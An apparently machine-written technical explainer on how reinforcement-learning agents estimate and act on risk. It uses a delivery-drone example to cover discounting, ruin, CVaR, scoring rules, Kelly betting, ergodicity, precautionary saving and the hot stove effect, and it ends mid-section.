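# Long-term prudence and the calibration of risk estimates in agents that learn from outcomes

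## Learning from outcomes, chance, and what prudence and calibration mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. The program, called an agent, acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts to take high-scoring actions more often. Engineers have long used this method for board games and control problems. They now also use it to train language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, by scoring whether the code they write runs or whether they complete a task.

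Agents that learn from outcomes often work in stochastic settings, where the same action in the same situation can lead to different results. This makes learning harder, because a good choice sometimes ends badly, a reckless one often ends well, and the agent has only a limited record from which to estimate how likely the bad outcomes are. Prudence here means choosing well over the long run, given the real odds. Calibration means that the risks the agent has learned to expect match how often those outcomes occur. An agent can have either without the other, since it may estimate probabilities accurately but pursue an objective that ignores them, or pursue a sound objective but choose badly because its estimates are wrong.

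### The parts of a learning agent

A delivery drone makes one trip a day. Its *state* is the information about its situation that it can act on. In this example, the state is that the drone is at the depot in working order. It has two *actions*, taking the valley route or the ridge route. After each action it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The valley always earns 10. The ridge is shorter and earns 14 on nine days out of ten on average, but on the other days a gust brings the drone down and the reward is −10. We assume for now that a workshop repairs it overnight. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, such as "always take the ridge".

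The *return* is the total reward over an episode or a lifetime. Usually later rewards count for less: a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay, so that

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward. With γ = 0.9, always taking the valley has a value of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Always taking the ridge earns 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × (−10) = 11.6 per day on average, so its value is 116.

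The drone does not start out with these figures. It has to build a *value estimate*, and the plainest way is to average the returns of finished episodes. Most methods instead use *bootstrapping*, which means updating an estimate towards another estimate before the final outcome is in. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent moves its estimate a small fraction η of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

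$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose the estimate is 100 and η is 0.1. A good day on the ridge gives a target of 14 + 90 = 104 and raises the estimate to 100.4. A crash instead gives a target of 80 and lowers it to 98. The route can be judged only from the balance of many such steps. In larger problems, a neural network called the *critic* produces the estimates, and learning adjusts the network.

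If a crash instead destroys the drone, it earns nothing afterwards. This is *ruin*, a loss after which the agent cannot continue or recover. The value v of always flying the ridge now satisfies v = 11.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, where one 0.9 is the discount factor and the other is the drone's chance of surviving the day. That gives about 61, against 100 for the valley, so the valley is now the better route even though each day's odds and rewards are unchanged. With a discount factor below about 0.62, the ridge is better again, because the future trips lost in a crash count for too little to outweigh its higher expected daily reward.

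### Learning in the weights and learning within a run

An agent built on a neural network can learn in two ways. Training changes its *weights*, the numbers inside the network that determine its response to any input, and the change carries over into every later episode. The agent can also adapt during a single run while its weights stay fixed, if its input includes a record of what has happened so far.

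A language model agent, which acts through tools over many steps, can learn from outcomes in either of two ways. A developer can run it through thousands of tasks and update its weights based on the results. Or the developer can deploy it with frozen weights, and it will base later choices on the growing transcript of its actions and their results. If the transcript shows two crashes on the ridge, the agent may switch to the valley on the third day. It loses that lesson when the transcript is gone, unless it has some store of notes.

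Training an agent's weights can give it the ability to learn within a run. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) builds on earlier findings that an agent with memory, trained across many different tasks, tends towards a Bayes-optimal policy. It behaves as if it began each task with prior beliefs, updated them on each observation, and chose the action with the highest expected return. Such an agent ignores how widely returns vary around their average, and it treats a guessed probability exactly like a known one. Its priors also come from the training tasks, and a wrong prior about a rare hazard will often go uncorrected during a run. If a hazard strikes on 1% of steps, for example, a run of fifty steps has a 60% chance of containing no instance of it.

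### Chance and lack of knowledge

The drone faces two kinds of uncertainty on the ridge. Even if the crash rate is known to be 10%, nobody can predict which day will bring the gust. This is *chance uncertainty* (aleatoric), and learning can't reduce it. *Knowledge uncertainty* (epistemic) comes from too little data, and learning can remove it. The drone has a 35% chance of flying the ridge ten times without a crash. In that case its record shows 14 for every flight, as it would on a perfectly safe route.

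Grau-Moya and colleagues make a similar distinction using the economist Frank Knight's older terms, *risk* and *ambiguity*. The match is close but not exact, because Knight's ambiguity also covers probabilities that nobody can determine. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe an ambiguity-averse agent as one that keeps a set of candidate models and values each action by the least favourable of them. Suppose the drone has candidate crash rates of 2%, 10% and 30% for the ridge. The ridge is then worth 13.5, 11.6 or 6.8 a day. The worst case is below the valley's 10, so the drone takes the valley. After a thousand recorded flights, only rates near 10% remain plausible. The worst case rises to nearly 11.6 and the drone takes the ridge, although one flight in ten still ends in a crash. In their terms, learning has reduced ambiguity to risk. They also describe a blunter option, in which the agent takes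 a default action or stops whenever its candidate models disagree too much.

The paper considers the objection that an agent could simply average over the candidates and treat the result as the probability. It concedes that a prior over the unknown quantities turns ambiguity into ordinary risk. In reply, it cites Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which people preferred bets with known odds even after the payoffs were swapped, a pattern that no single fixed prior can produce. The experiments are evidence of how people choose, but they don't establish whether people do better by choosing this way. For the drone, that depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong guess would be.

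### Prudence, risk aversion and the economist's prudence

*Prudence* here means choosing what serves the agent's stated long-run goal given the true probabilities, including the chance of irreversible losses. If the goal is total discounted earnings at γ = 0.9, with no added aversion to risk, the ridge is prudent for the drone that the workshop can repair, and the valley is prudent for the drone that a crash destroys.

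*Risk aversion* is a preference for less variable outcomes at the same average. One simple version, which Grau-Moya and colleagues use for illustration, values an action by its mean reward plus β times its variance, with β below zero for a risk-averse agent. The ridge has a mean of 11.6 and a variance of 51.84. At β = −0.01 it scores 11.1, still higher than the valley. At β = −1 it scores −40.2, although the worst possible outcome there is −10. The drone would then accept a certain loss of 30 to avoid the ridge, which would be imprudent. Risk aversion and prudence can coincide, and sometimes the goal itself requires caution, as with the Kelly rule for sizing repeated bets, but the two need separate arguments.

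Economists use "prudence" in a third sense. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, used it for the readiness "to prepare and forearm oneself in the face of uncertainty", and kept "risk aversion" for how much a person dislikes uncertainty. His standard case is saving. A person with 20 to spend over two periods, and logarithmic utility in each, spends 10 now if her income is certain. If her second-period income is equally likely to be 5 higher or 5 lower, she does best by spending about 8.9 now and keeping the other 1.1 as a buffer, because the marginal utility of spending today then equals its expected marginal utility tomorrow. With quadratic utility she would also dislike the gamble, but she would still spend 10. The difference comes from the third derivative of the utility function v, which is positive for the logarithm and zero for the quadratic. Kimball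 measures the strength of the precautionary motive by −v‴/v″. He also warned in a footnote that the word "prudence" would mean different things in different contexts. An agent can be prudent in the sense used for the drone without holding any buffer.

### The average of the worst cases

Designers who want a cautious agent often replace the mean with *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average outcome within the worst given fraction of cases. Write α for that fraction and Z for the outcome. The definition in *Return Capping* (2025), a paper on training agents for this objective, has two steps. The value at risk at level x, VaRₓ, is the smallest outcome z for which the probability of getting z or less reaches x. CVaR then averages these over all levels up to α:

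$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_x(Z)\,dx$$

For the ridge, VaRₓ is −10 for levels up to 0.1 and 14 above that. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of its days is therefore half crashes and half ordinary good days, and its average is (0.1 × (−10) + 0.1 × 14)/0.2 = 2. Every day in the valley yields 10, so its worst fifth also averages 10. The ridge has a higher mean than the valley, 11.6 to 10, but a lower CVaR at this level, 2 to 10.

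A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the value at risk. This is correct for continuous outcomes but can fail for discrete ones. On the ridge, the value at risk at level 0.2 is 14 and every outcome is at or below 14, so the shortcut wrongly returns the plain mean, 11.6. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) gives an example with losses of 0, 10 and 50 at probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The average loss in the worst tenth is 30, but the shortcut gives 20. Agents whose tasks simply succeed or fail also have discrete outcomes, so the exact formula matters for them.

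Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked with continuous losses on investment portfolios, and named the level from the other end, so that their 0.95 is an α of 0.05. Their main result recasts CVaR as the solution of an easy optimisation. For payoffs instead of losses, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_c \Big\{ c - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c - Z,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

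For the ridge, the best c is 14, which gives 14 − 5 × 0.1 × 24 = 2, as before. An agent can estimate the expectation in this formula from sampled outcomes without first working out the whole distribution.

A lower α makes the agent more cautious. CVaR is the mean at α = 1 and the worst case at α = 0, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) sets out. The drone switches to the valley when α falls below 0.6. But a single day's rewards have the same CVaR whether or not the workshop can repair the drone, so at α = 0.2 it takes the valley in both cases. That is the right choice if a crash would destroy the drone, but a repairable drone gives up 1.6 a day indefinitely to avoid a loss it could easily recover from.

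### Calibration and discrimination

With a crash probability of p, the ridge earns an average of 14 − 24p per day, which beats the valley as long as p is below 1/6. If a crash means ruin and γ is 0.9, the threshold drops to about 3.5%. The drone's choice therefore depends on its learned estimate of p, and an error does harm when it moves that estimate across the threshold.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example from the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), it snows on 90% of the days for which the forecast gave a 90% chance of snow. To check this, an evaluator sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability and compares the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. A *reliability diagram* plots these pairs, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side, and a calibrated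 forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. *Expected calibration error* boils the plot down to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency}_b - \text{mean forecast}_b\,\big|$$

Measuring calibration takes a lot of data. In a bin of twenty flights with a true crash rate of 10%, chance alone typically shifts the observed rate by about 7 percentage points.

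*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen crash day received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen safe day, counting ties as half; 0.5 means no discrimination. To see how much discrimination can differ from calibration, suppose that one day in five is windy, with a 42% crash rate on the ridge, and the rest are calm, with a 2% rate. The overall crash rate is still 10%. Three forecasters advise a repairable drone, which flies the ridge whenever the stated crash probability is below 1/6.

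| Forecaster | States on windy days | States on calm days | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score | Mean daily reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 11.6 |
| Informed | 42% | 2% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.064 | 12.8 |
| Alarmist | 90% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.226 | 10.0 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell windy days from calm ones. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) observe that forecasts from historical averages are always calibrated but often lack *sharpness*, meaning how concentrated a forecast is. They hold that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. The alarmist ranks the days exactly as well as the informed forecaster, but it does the most damage because both of its numbers are above the threshold, so the drone never takes the ridge. The alarmist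 is still easier to fix, because with enough outcome data an engineer can map its 90% to 42% and its 40% to 2%. Relabelling can't fix the base-rate forecaster, which gives 10% every day.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The table's *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was in 1950 the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

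$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term vanishes only at q = p, so an agent does best only by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. The absolute difference |outcome − q| lacks this property, although it looks just as reasonable. For a 10% crash risk, its expected value is 0.18 if the agent forecasts 10% and 0.10 if it forecasts 0%, so training an agent to minimize it would teach the agent to report zero for every risk below one half.

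The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.090, which is p(1 − p) for p = 0.1. Knowing which days are windy lowers the informed forecaster's score by 0.026, to 0.064. The alarmist gets the same reduction, but its miscalibration adds 0.162. Expected calibration error measures only miscalibration, so it is zero for the base-rate forecaster.

If a hazard strikes 1% of the time, stating 0% instead of 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001, a difference too small for almost any evaluation to detect. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper, but it becomes infinite the first time an event with a stated probability of zero occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data,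 so the choice of score has to fit the use. An agent that faces ruin needs a score that is sensitive to small probabilities. Comparisons across tasks also need care, because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with how predictable the situations were. For example, where failures happen 1% of the time, a constant forecast of 1% already has a Brier score of about 0.01.

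### Predicted ranges of returns

Agents that care about long-run results have to predict returns as well as single events, and calibration applies to both. A 90% interval should contain 90% of realised returns, and the share it actually contains is its *coverage*. In a hundred flights on the ridge, without discounting, the repairable drone earns 1,400 minus 24 for each crash. If the true crash rate is 10%, there is about a 90% chance of between 6 and 15 crashes, so the 90% interval for the return is 1,040 to 1,256. If the drone has learned a crash rate of 5%, its own 90% interval is 1,208 to 1,352, and the actual return falls inside it only 32% of the time. The drone's interval accounts for chance in the number of crashes but not for uncertainty about the crash rate.

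Like calibration for single events, coverage can be good even when the forecast is uninformative, because an interval wide enough to hold every possible return never misses. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that, in its usual form, adds the interval's width to a penalty for each miss. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside.

The continuous ranked probability score evaluates a whole predicted distribution. It adds up the Brier score for the event "the return is at most x" over every threshold x. For one day on the ridge, a forecast of 14 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1 scores 2.16 on average. A critic that outputs only the correct mean, read as a forecast of exactly 11.6, averages 4.32.

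## What the training objective counts as a good long-run choice

The usual training objective is expected return, an average over possible futures. An agent with exactly calibrated probabilities can maximise expected return and still lose almost everything it owns. This can happen because losses compound or because the discount factor gives late losses almost no weight.

### Averages over agents and growth over time

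Suppose an agent bets all its wealth on a fair coin in every round. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so expected wealth grows 5% a round. But a typical run has about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the agent typically loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

Both figures are correct, and the gap between them grows quickly. An agent that starts with 100 has an expected wealth of about 13,150 after 100 rounds, but a median wealth of 0.52. Only 14% of runs end with more than the starting amount. More than half of the expected value comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 runs.

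*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses this bet to explain why expected return can mislead. A reward process is *ergodic* if the average along one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs at a single moment. For an ergodic process, maximising the average over runs is also good for the individual agent. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, because each reward depends on the rewards before it. In the paper's simulation of ten agents that stake everything, all ten finish near zero.

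The paper opens with a delivery robot that faces much the same choice as the drone that a crash destroys. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip against 80 for the safe one, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually. A longer horizon is enough to correct the choice here, because the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips. In the coin game, however, staking everything maximises expected wealth at every horizon.

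The agent can still profit from the coin by staking less. If it bets a fraction f of its wealth, the multipliers become 1 + 0.5f and 1 − 0.4f. At f = 0.25 they are 1.125 and 0.9, with a product of 1.0125, so typical wealth grows about 0.6% a round. No other fixed fraction does better, and at f = 0.5 growth falls to zero. Maximising the CVaR of a single round would not lead to this stake, because CVaR scales in proportion to f and is therefore maximised by betting everything or nothing.

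### The Kelly rule and the cost of overestimating an edge

The best stake comes from a short calculation. If r is the return per unit staked, wealth after n rounds is

$$W_n = W_0\,(1+f r_1)(1+f r_2)\cdots(1+f r_n)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms then settles on its expected value in almost every single run:

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{W_n}{W_0} \;\to\; g(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ln(1+fr)]$$

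The *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, is to choose the f that maximises g. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, derive it in this way and add that the same stake minimises the long-run time needed to reach a distant wealth target. For a bet at even odds with win probability p, a win adds the stake and a loss removes it, so

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. An agent with a 55% chance of winning should stake 10% of its wealth.

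The agent has to use its own estimate of p, so miscalibration costs it money. In the table, the true win chance is 0.55, and the agent sets its stake by applying the Kelly rule to its estimate. The last column gives its wealth after 55 wins in 100 bets if it starts with 100.

| Believed win chance | Stake | Growth per round | Wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.52 | 4% | +0.3% | 138 |
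| 0.55 | 10% | +0.5% | 165 |
| 0.60 | 20% | −0.01% | 99 |
| 0.65 | 30% | −1.6% | 20 |
| 0.75 | 50% | −8.5% | 0.01 |

Suppose a Kelly bettor has a 0.55 chance of winning a bet at even odds. Overestimating that chance by five percentage points wipes out the whole benefit of the advantage, and overestimating it by ten produces a steady loss. A bettor who underestimates the chance, and can decline the bet, only forgoes growth. At even odds, the bettor's expected growth rate equals ln 2 minus the expected logarithmic score of the stated probability, so lowering that score raises growth by the same amount. The Brier score is much less sensitive to the same error. Believing 0.65 instead of 0.55 raises its expected value only from 0.2475 to 0.2575.

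A common precaution is to stake only part of the Kelly fraction. In an example from Hakobyan and Lototsky, the win chance is 0.75 and the full Kelly stake is half of wealth, which gives a growth rate of 0.13 in log wealth. Staking a quarter of wealth instead still gives about 0.10, and by their formula it cuts the variance of log growth by more than three quarters. They also cite a finding that plugging estimated returns into the Kelly formula tends to overstate the right stake, at least for Gaussian log returns. Betting a reduced fraction then has much the same effect as shrinking an overconfident estimate. The protection is limited, since an agent in the table that believes its win chance is 0.75 and halves its stake to 25% still loses money.

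### What learning algorithms do with the bet

Because the lucky runs that raise the average are so rare, an agent learning from samples may miss some of them, but this seems to make it only partly careful. Baumann and colleagues describe an earlier test of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that shifts a policy in small steps towards actions that did better than expected. Its learned policies were less damaging than staking everything, but they still lost wealth over time. In a simpler game with one safe and one risky action, standard methods with various update rules learned to maximise expected value perfectly, and so picked the wrong action for long-run growth.

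Baumann and colleagues argue that average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximises reward per step over an unlimited horizon, would also fail, because it still takes an expectation over runs before comparing policies, and that expectation is highest for the full stake. They report no experiment on this.

Three remedies did work in the coin game. One changes the reward. The algorithm measures how the size of the agent's gains and losses grows with its wealth, then learns a function h that rescales wealth so that the swings are about the same size at every level. In the coin game, the swings are proportional to wealth, so a logarithm does this. The agent then receives the change in h as its reward instead of the change in wealth. PPO learned a winning policy from these rewards, and the method also improved results on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a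 jointed arm to a target. The method needs a record of how the return accumulates during a run, which not every learning algorithm collects.

Another remedy keeps the ordinary objective and adds a growth term to it:

$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{discounted return}] + w\,G$$

G is the growth rate along a single run, which the agent estimates from a geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. With w = 1, the agent learned to win the coin game. The designer has to tune both w and the window length, and the method so far works only with discrete actions.

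The remaining approach changes the training episodes. The agent faces the same choice many times within one episode and carries its wealth forward, so its updates reflect compounding. If the coin's multipliers stay fixed and the alternative is a safe action that leaves wealth unchanged, an agent that maximises expected wealth keeps gambling until the chance of tails reaches 56%, while one that maximises growth stops at 44%. Agents trained on the repeated problem moved the point at which they stopped gambling from near 56% to near 44%.

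Researchers have tried these approaches only on fairly simple problems. In the coin game, one transformation works in every situation, but in a richer task the right one could depend on the agent's state and action. Baumann and colleagues also point out that nobody yet has a good empirical measure of how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are, so it is hard to say how much ordinary agents lose by not accounting for non-ergodicity.

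### The objection from log utility

An economist could reply that expected-utility theory already covers this case without time averages. Hakobyan and Lototsky note that, under fairly general conditions, maximising long-run growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth. A person with logarithmic utility would therefore stake exactly a quarter of her wealth on the coin. On this view, the designer gave the agent the wrong utility function by rewarding it for raw wealth.

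On the growth argument, the logarithm comes from how wealth evolves, not from anyone's taste for risk. If the agent could only bet a fixed sum each round, gains and losses would add instead of multiplying, and by the same reasoning it should maximise expected winnings (setting aside the chance that it runs out of money). A designer can therefore use the argument to find the transformation from data, which is what the learned function h does. Baumann and colleagues accept that for some reward dynamics their transformations match ones already used in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

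Both accounts recommend the same stake in the coin game, so its results can't decide between them. The objection is strongest for short horizons. Over ten rounds, staking everything gives an expected multiple of 1.63 and a median of 0.59. Someone who values each extra unit of money equally makes no mistake by accepting that bet. An owner who pools the wealth of a thousand agents and divides it again after every round is also right to accept it, since the pool grows at nearly 5% a round. The growth criterion is right for an agent that must keep going for a long time with whatever its own earlier results left it. Whether an agent is in that position depends on its task, and the designer has to build that into the objective.

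### How discounting shrinks distant losses

Discounting causes a separate problem, even when outcomes don't compound. At γ = 0.99, a loss 500 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.0066, so the agent will accept a certain loss of up to 152 at that step in exchange for a gain of 1 now. If the stated goal is total reward over the agent's working life, this trade is imprudent, even though it maximizes the discounted objective.

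As the drone showed, a low enough discount factor can also make it worthwhile to risk ruin, and the same calculation gives a general price for that risk. Suppose a safe action earns 1 per step, while a risky one earns 1 + b and destroys the agent with probability h after each step. Their values are 1/(1 − γ) and (1 + b)/(1 − γ(1 − h)), so the agent takes the risky action whenever

$$b > \frac{\gamma h}{1-\gamma}$$

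To accept a 0.1% chance of ruin per step, the agent needs a bonus of 0.9% at γ = 0.9, about 10% at γ = 0.99 and about 100% at γ = 0.999. An agent taking this risk has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, yet with γ = 0.9 it would do so for a 1% increase in reward. Developers often choose the discount factor partly because a lower one makes training more stable, but their choice also determines how much extra reward the agent needs to risk ruin.

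A higher discount factor does not make an agent stake less in the coin game, because a larger stake raises the expected reward in every round, however the rounds are weighted. Baumann and colleagues leave open how discounting and ergodicity are properly connected in reinforcement learning.

### Caution and gambling near a catastrophe

An agent that maximises plain expected return can nevertheless look strongly averse to risk, or strongly attracted to it, depending on how close it is to ruin. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent whose state S is a whole number, such as its remaining funds. At zero or below it suffers a catastrophe and the episode ends. A safe action changes S by a fixed amount Δₛ. A risky one raises S by Δ_w with probability p and otherwise changes it by a negative amount Δ_ℓ. The reward is simply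 the change in S. The best policy follows from the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of a state to the best available sum of expected reward and discounted next value:

$$V(S) = \max\big\{\Delta_s + \gamma V(S+\Delta_s),\;\; p[\Delta_w + \gamma V(S+\Delta_w)] + (1-p)[\Delta_\ell + \gamma V(S+\Delta_\ell)]\big\}$$

In one of Chen's growing environments, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but with γ = 0.95 the agent takes the safe action in all 30 states closest to catastrophe, where a single loss would end the episode. Once it is far enough away to survive a loss, it starts taking the risky action.

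In a declining environment the pattern reverses. The safe action subtracts 16, and the risky one adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average of −18. The agent mostly plays safe, but it gambles in the 16 states nearest to catastrophe. From S = 10, for example, the safe action leads to immediate ruin, while the risky one has a 40% chance of reaching 40. Gambling was the best choice in the state nearest to ruin in all 69 declining environments that Chen solved. Ruin is certain in the long run under any policy, but the discounted objective makes it worth delaying. So the gamble is prudent for that objective if the decline is real. An agent that wrongly believed its position was declining could gamble and lose a position that it might have saved.

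Chen compares these patterns with prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose under risk. In that theory people tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, and they weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. For the artificial agent, Chen defines a loss sensitivity λ as the drop in V after a loss divided by the rise in V after a win. Far from the boundary in a growing environment, it approaches

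$$\bar\lambda = \frac{z^{-r}-1}{1-z}, \qquad \text{where } \gamma\,[\,pz + (1-p)z^{-r}\,] = 1 \text{ and } 0<z<1$$

Here r is the size of a loss relative to a win. The possibility of catastrophe lowers the value of every state by an amount that shrinks geometrically with distance from the boundary. A win multiplies this shortfall by z and a loss multiplies it by z⁻ʳ, so the formula divides what a loss adds to the shortfall by what a win removes. In the growing example, r is 1.25, z is about 0.60 and the ratio is 2.23. When wins and losses are equal in size, the ratio is still 2.14. Across 343 numerical solutions, the formula explained 99.9% of the variation in the ratio.

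The ratio is a poor guide to how carefully the agent behaves, despite its striking resemblance to the human figure. The formula applies far from the boundary, where the agent always gambles. Lowering the discount factor also raises the ratio while making the agent more reckless. With γ = 0.1 in the growing example, solving the same equation gives a ratio of about 29, but the agent takes the risky action in every state. Chen claims only that a catastrophic boundary is enough to produce patterns similar to human loss aversion, not that the model explains it.

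Chen then tested whether an agent could learn this behaviour without knowing the odds, using *Q-learning*, which keeps a value estimate for each pair of state and action and updates it from sampled steps. After 500,000 episodes, the learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in the growing environment and 1.00 in the declining one, and the cautious and gambling regions appeared in the right places. The values could still be wrong in the few dozen states near the boundary, since the correlation covers a thousand states, and Chen treats the match as qualitative. The training conditions were also generous. Episodes began at random states, half of the agent's decision steps were exploratory, and the agent started afresh after every catastrophe, which an agent that can be ruined only once cannot do.

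### Learning to save against bad luck

Saving is a more forgiving test of long-run choice, because an agent that saves badly runs short of money instead of being destroyed. An agent's choices can be compared with a computed optimum that reflects the precautionary motive Kimball described. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a saver who receives a random income between 1 and 5 each period, earns 2% interest and has a discount factor of 0.95. The reward for consuming c is −1/c, which heavily penalizes periods of low consumption and gives the saver a reason to hold a buffer.

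After 100,000 training episodes, a Q-learning agent consumed and saved the same amounts as the computed optimal policy at every wealth level, with at most one exception. Both policies earned a discounted return of −4.941. In a small problem, an agent can therefore learn from outcomes how much to save as a precaution, given a lot of practice and fixed income probabilities.

Rawat then lowered the odds of a good income, which cut average income from 3.8 to 2.4, and kept the learned policy fixed. The policy's return fell by 76%, to about −8.69. Most of that drop came from the lower income, since even a saver who knew the new odds would have got only −7.61. The outdated policy accounts for the rest, a bit under a third of the loss. Training the agent against somewhat pessimistic income odds recovered little of that part, raising the return to −8.49.

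With less experience, the amount an agent saves depends on its luck. Kaplowitz (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, gave simulated households a neural network that already matched the computed optimum, then let it keep learning from each household's own income, with one update per quarter. In one experiment, two households started with equal wealth, but one was unemployed for four quarters while the other stayed in work. Afterwards, the unlucky household consumed less than the optimum when its assets were low, and the lucky one consumed more than the optimum at every asset level. The true odds of losing or finding a job had not changed. Each update used only that quarter's income, and four similar quarters in a row were enough to shift the policy.

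Kaplowitz wants to explain why real households stay frugal after a spell of unemployment, so the model's departure from the optimum is a strength for that purpose, but it would be a fault in an agent meant to be prudent. The step size shrinks over time, and in long simulations behaviour seems to drift back towards the optimum, though this may take a household many quarters.

How much an agent that starts with no knowledge learns to save depends heavily on how much it explores. Shi (2022), in *Learning from zero*, trained an agent with a critic and a separate policy network to divide its output between consumption and investment. After about 150 episodes, an agent with a moderate level of random exploration came close to the optimal saving rate of about 40% of output. One that explored little consumed almost everything, and one that explored a lot saved almost everything. The optimal rate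 in this model is the same however risky income is, so the experiment tests whether an agent can learn to save, not whether it learns to save as a precaution. An agent that saves nothing may also struggle to recover because, as *An Economy of Neural Networks* (2021) points out, it only experiences having no wealth and so can't learn what savings would have been worth.

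## How an agent's own choices bias what it learns about risk

A weather forecaster sees the next day's weather regardless of what she predicted. An agent that learns from outcomes usually sees only the result of the action it took, so its current beliefs affect what data it gets next. A drone that believes the ridge is dangerous flies through the valley instead and learns nothing more about the ridge. An agent is therefore less likely to correct an overestimate of risk than an underestimate, because an overestimate leads it to avoid the action that would reveal the error.

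### The hot stove effect

If an option disappoints early, the learner avoids it and never finds out that the bad results were only bad luck. If an option does well early, the learner tries it again, and the new results lower the inflated estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then would not sit on a cold one either.

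Suppose the drone can fly the valley, which always earns 10, or a new coast route, which earns 16 with a tailwind and 4 with a headwind. The two winds are equally likely, so the coast also averages 10. The drone flies the coast on the first day. After that, it takes whichever route has the higher average so far, or the coast if they tie.

Half of all drones meet a headwind on the first day and earn only 4 at the coast. They never return, so they still value it at 4 a year later. The other half earn 16 and go back. After three days, a quarter of this second group have averaged 8, half have averaged 12 and a quarter have averaged 16, for a mean of 12. Their mean overestimate has shrunk from 6 to 2, while the first group's underestimate is still 6. The mean estimate across all drones is therefore 8, below the coast's true average of 10, although every drone averaged its own results correctly.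 By then 62.5% of the drones have given up the coast, and after 100 days 92% have. Even if the coast earned 17 or 5, and so beat the valley by 1 a day on average, half the drones would still abandon it after one trip.

Some evidence points to the same pattern in people. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, describes a finding by Dittmar and Duchin that executives who had earlier worked at firms hit by bankruptcy or other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. But the finding doesn't show whether this caution is a bias or a sound lesson, since an executive who has lived through a bankruptcy may also know more about how bankruptcies happen.

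### Learners that only sample less

The drones in the example give up a route completely, but many learners only choose a disappointing option less often. Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that choosing it less often is enough to produce the bias. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The average of all its samples then has an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

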